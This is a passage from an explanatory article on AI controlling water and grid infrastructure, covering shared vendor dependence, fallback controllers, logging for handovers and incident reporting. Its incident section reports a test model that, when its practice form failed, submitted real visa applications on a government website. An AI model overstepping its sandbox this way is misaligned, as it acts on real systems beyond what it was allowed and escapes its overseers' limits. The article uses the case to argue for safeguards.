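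The average and each utility's own estimate are the same in both cases, but the consequences differ because utilities help one another. A utility that loses its AI can borrow staff and portable pumps from its neighbours, unless the neighbours need them too. Similar behaviour can cause trouble even without a failure. If 100 utilities follow the same model and start their pumps the moment electricity becomes cheap, the grid has to supply all of them at once.

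The dependence is also circular, as *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out. Grids and communications networks increasingly use AI, which itself needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. An AI meant to help restore the grid after a blackout may be unreachable because the communications network has lost power, so the procedure for restarting the grid has to work without the AI.

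Vendors can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it gradually. If five of the 100 utilities receive it a week before the others, a fault that appears within the week affects only those five. Gradual release doesn't help with an outage at the vendor, for which utilities need fallbacks that run locally. Regulators are in the best position to notice shared dependence because they can compare utilities' inventories. Under New York's order, utilities are asked what kind of model they use. To identify shared dependence, a regulator would also need to know the vendor, the version and where the model runs.

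### Carnegie's case for acting now

*Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026, proposes that governments and businesses apply to AI the practices that critical systems already use to manage the risks of new technology. Pendleton and colleagues want this done before AI is so deeply embedded that problems are too difficult or expensive to fix. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course.

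Their main precedent is the internet. Utilities started connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, one of the three, gives a more specific list for the infrastructure that supports AI: map it, harden it, and stress-test it to make sure the failure of one component doesn't spread. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, reached a similar position in November in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, although its main concern is attackers who use AI.

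The obvious objection is cost. James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, said CISA's isolation programme had the right doctrine but lacked investment from operators, according to an article on longform.social. His company would benefit from that investment, but the point also applies to Carnegie's agenda. A small water utility can agree with every recommendation and be unable to afford a second controller.

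For the tank, the cost of a fallback depends mostly on when the utility pays for it. To use invented figures, suppose the AI saves 40 euros a day, or 14,600 a year, and keeping the old controller in working order costs 6,000 a year. The AI is still worth having. If the utility scraps the old controller and later has to buy and certify a new one for 80,000 euros, it loses more than five years of savings. Most plants that install AI today already have a working conventional controller, and keeping it will never be cheaper than it is now. If a fallback costs more than the AI saves, the AI isn't worth installing there.

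A second objection is that such requirements would delay useful technology. A six-month wait would cost this utility about 7,300 euros, a modest price for a tested handover. Delay matters more for an AI that prevents accidents, such as one that finds leaks or failing bearings. But such tools mostly give advice and require little more than staff who can work without them, so there is no reason to delay their use for the tests that an AI controlling a pump must pass.

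Acting early also risks locking in the wrong rules. AI models change every few months, so a rule about a particular type of model could soon be obsolete. But a requirement that a utility be able to supply its customers for 30 days without any AI vendor would still make sense after several generations of models. Carnegie's argument about timing is stronger for requirements like this than for detailed rules about the models themselves. The internet precedent doesn't show how much early action would have saved.

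### What the logs must record

After a handover, an investigator has to reconstruct what the AI knew, what it did and what happened to the water. CISA's example of a monitored AI keeps timestamps, inputs and outputs. A pump controller or agent needs a longer record:

- the readings and text that the AI received, including any it ignored
- the version of the model, its instructions and the tools it could use
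- each command it proposed, and whether the gate released, changed or blocked it
- the flow and level afterwards, from instruments the AI does not control
- the time of each step in the handover, and who or what carried it out

A log may be unusable if its records arrive too late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps, all problems that Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* lists. Suppose the gate's log shows a stop command at 14:02:10 and the pump's log shows full power at 14:02:40. If the two clocks may differ by a minute, nobody can tell whether the pump failed to act on the command or had not yet received it. Isolation makes this worse, because a plant that disconnects from its time server loses its common clock when operators most need accurate records.

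Evidence can also disappear during the repair. Restarting the AI may erase its recent inputs, and a vendor may replace the model before anyone saves a copy. In a working plant, restoring service comes first, so the system should save both the inputs and the model automatically when a handover begins.

### Reporting incidents and learning from them

Operators can learn from each other's incidents even when no damage is done. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which were processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A utility that trains an agent on a simulated pump could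 face the same problem if the simulator crashes and the agent can reach the real pump, so the utility should block that access before the simulation starts.

After the disclosure, a White House task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. The guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA came a day after that appointment and asks organisations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

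The definition of a control incident in NIST's *AI Incident Management* would leave out many failures at a water utility. It covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, and that compromise human oversight or the limits on the agent's task. A forecast that drifts until the tank runs low would not count, and neither would a pump command that an attacker planted in a work order. NIST plans separate recommendations for harm from misuse and malfunction, according to the same document. Until those exist, operators could base their own reporting rules on the physical effect, such as a level outside its limits or an unplanned handover, because on the first day nobody may know whether the cause was an attacker, the model or a sensor.

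It is also unclear who has to report what. The vendor may hold the model's records while the utility holds the plant's, and investigators would need both to explain an accident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. Operators can settle part of this now by specifying in the contract what evidence the vendor must keep, for how long, and how soon the vendor must hand it over.

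Reports should also include near misses, such as commands that the gate blocked and handovers that succeeded with only seconds to spare. Most engineers will never see a fault that occurs once in 50 years at their utility. A group of 100 utilities that share their reports will see it about twice a year, and each time the others can check their own plants for the same weakness.
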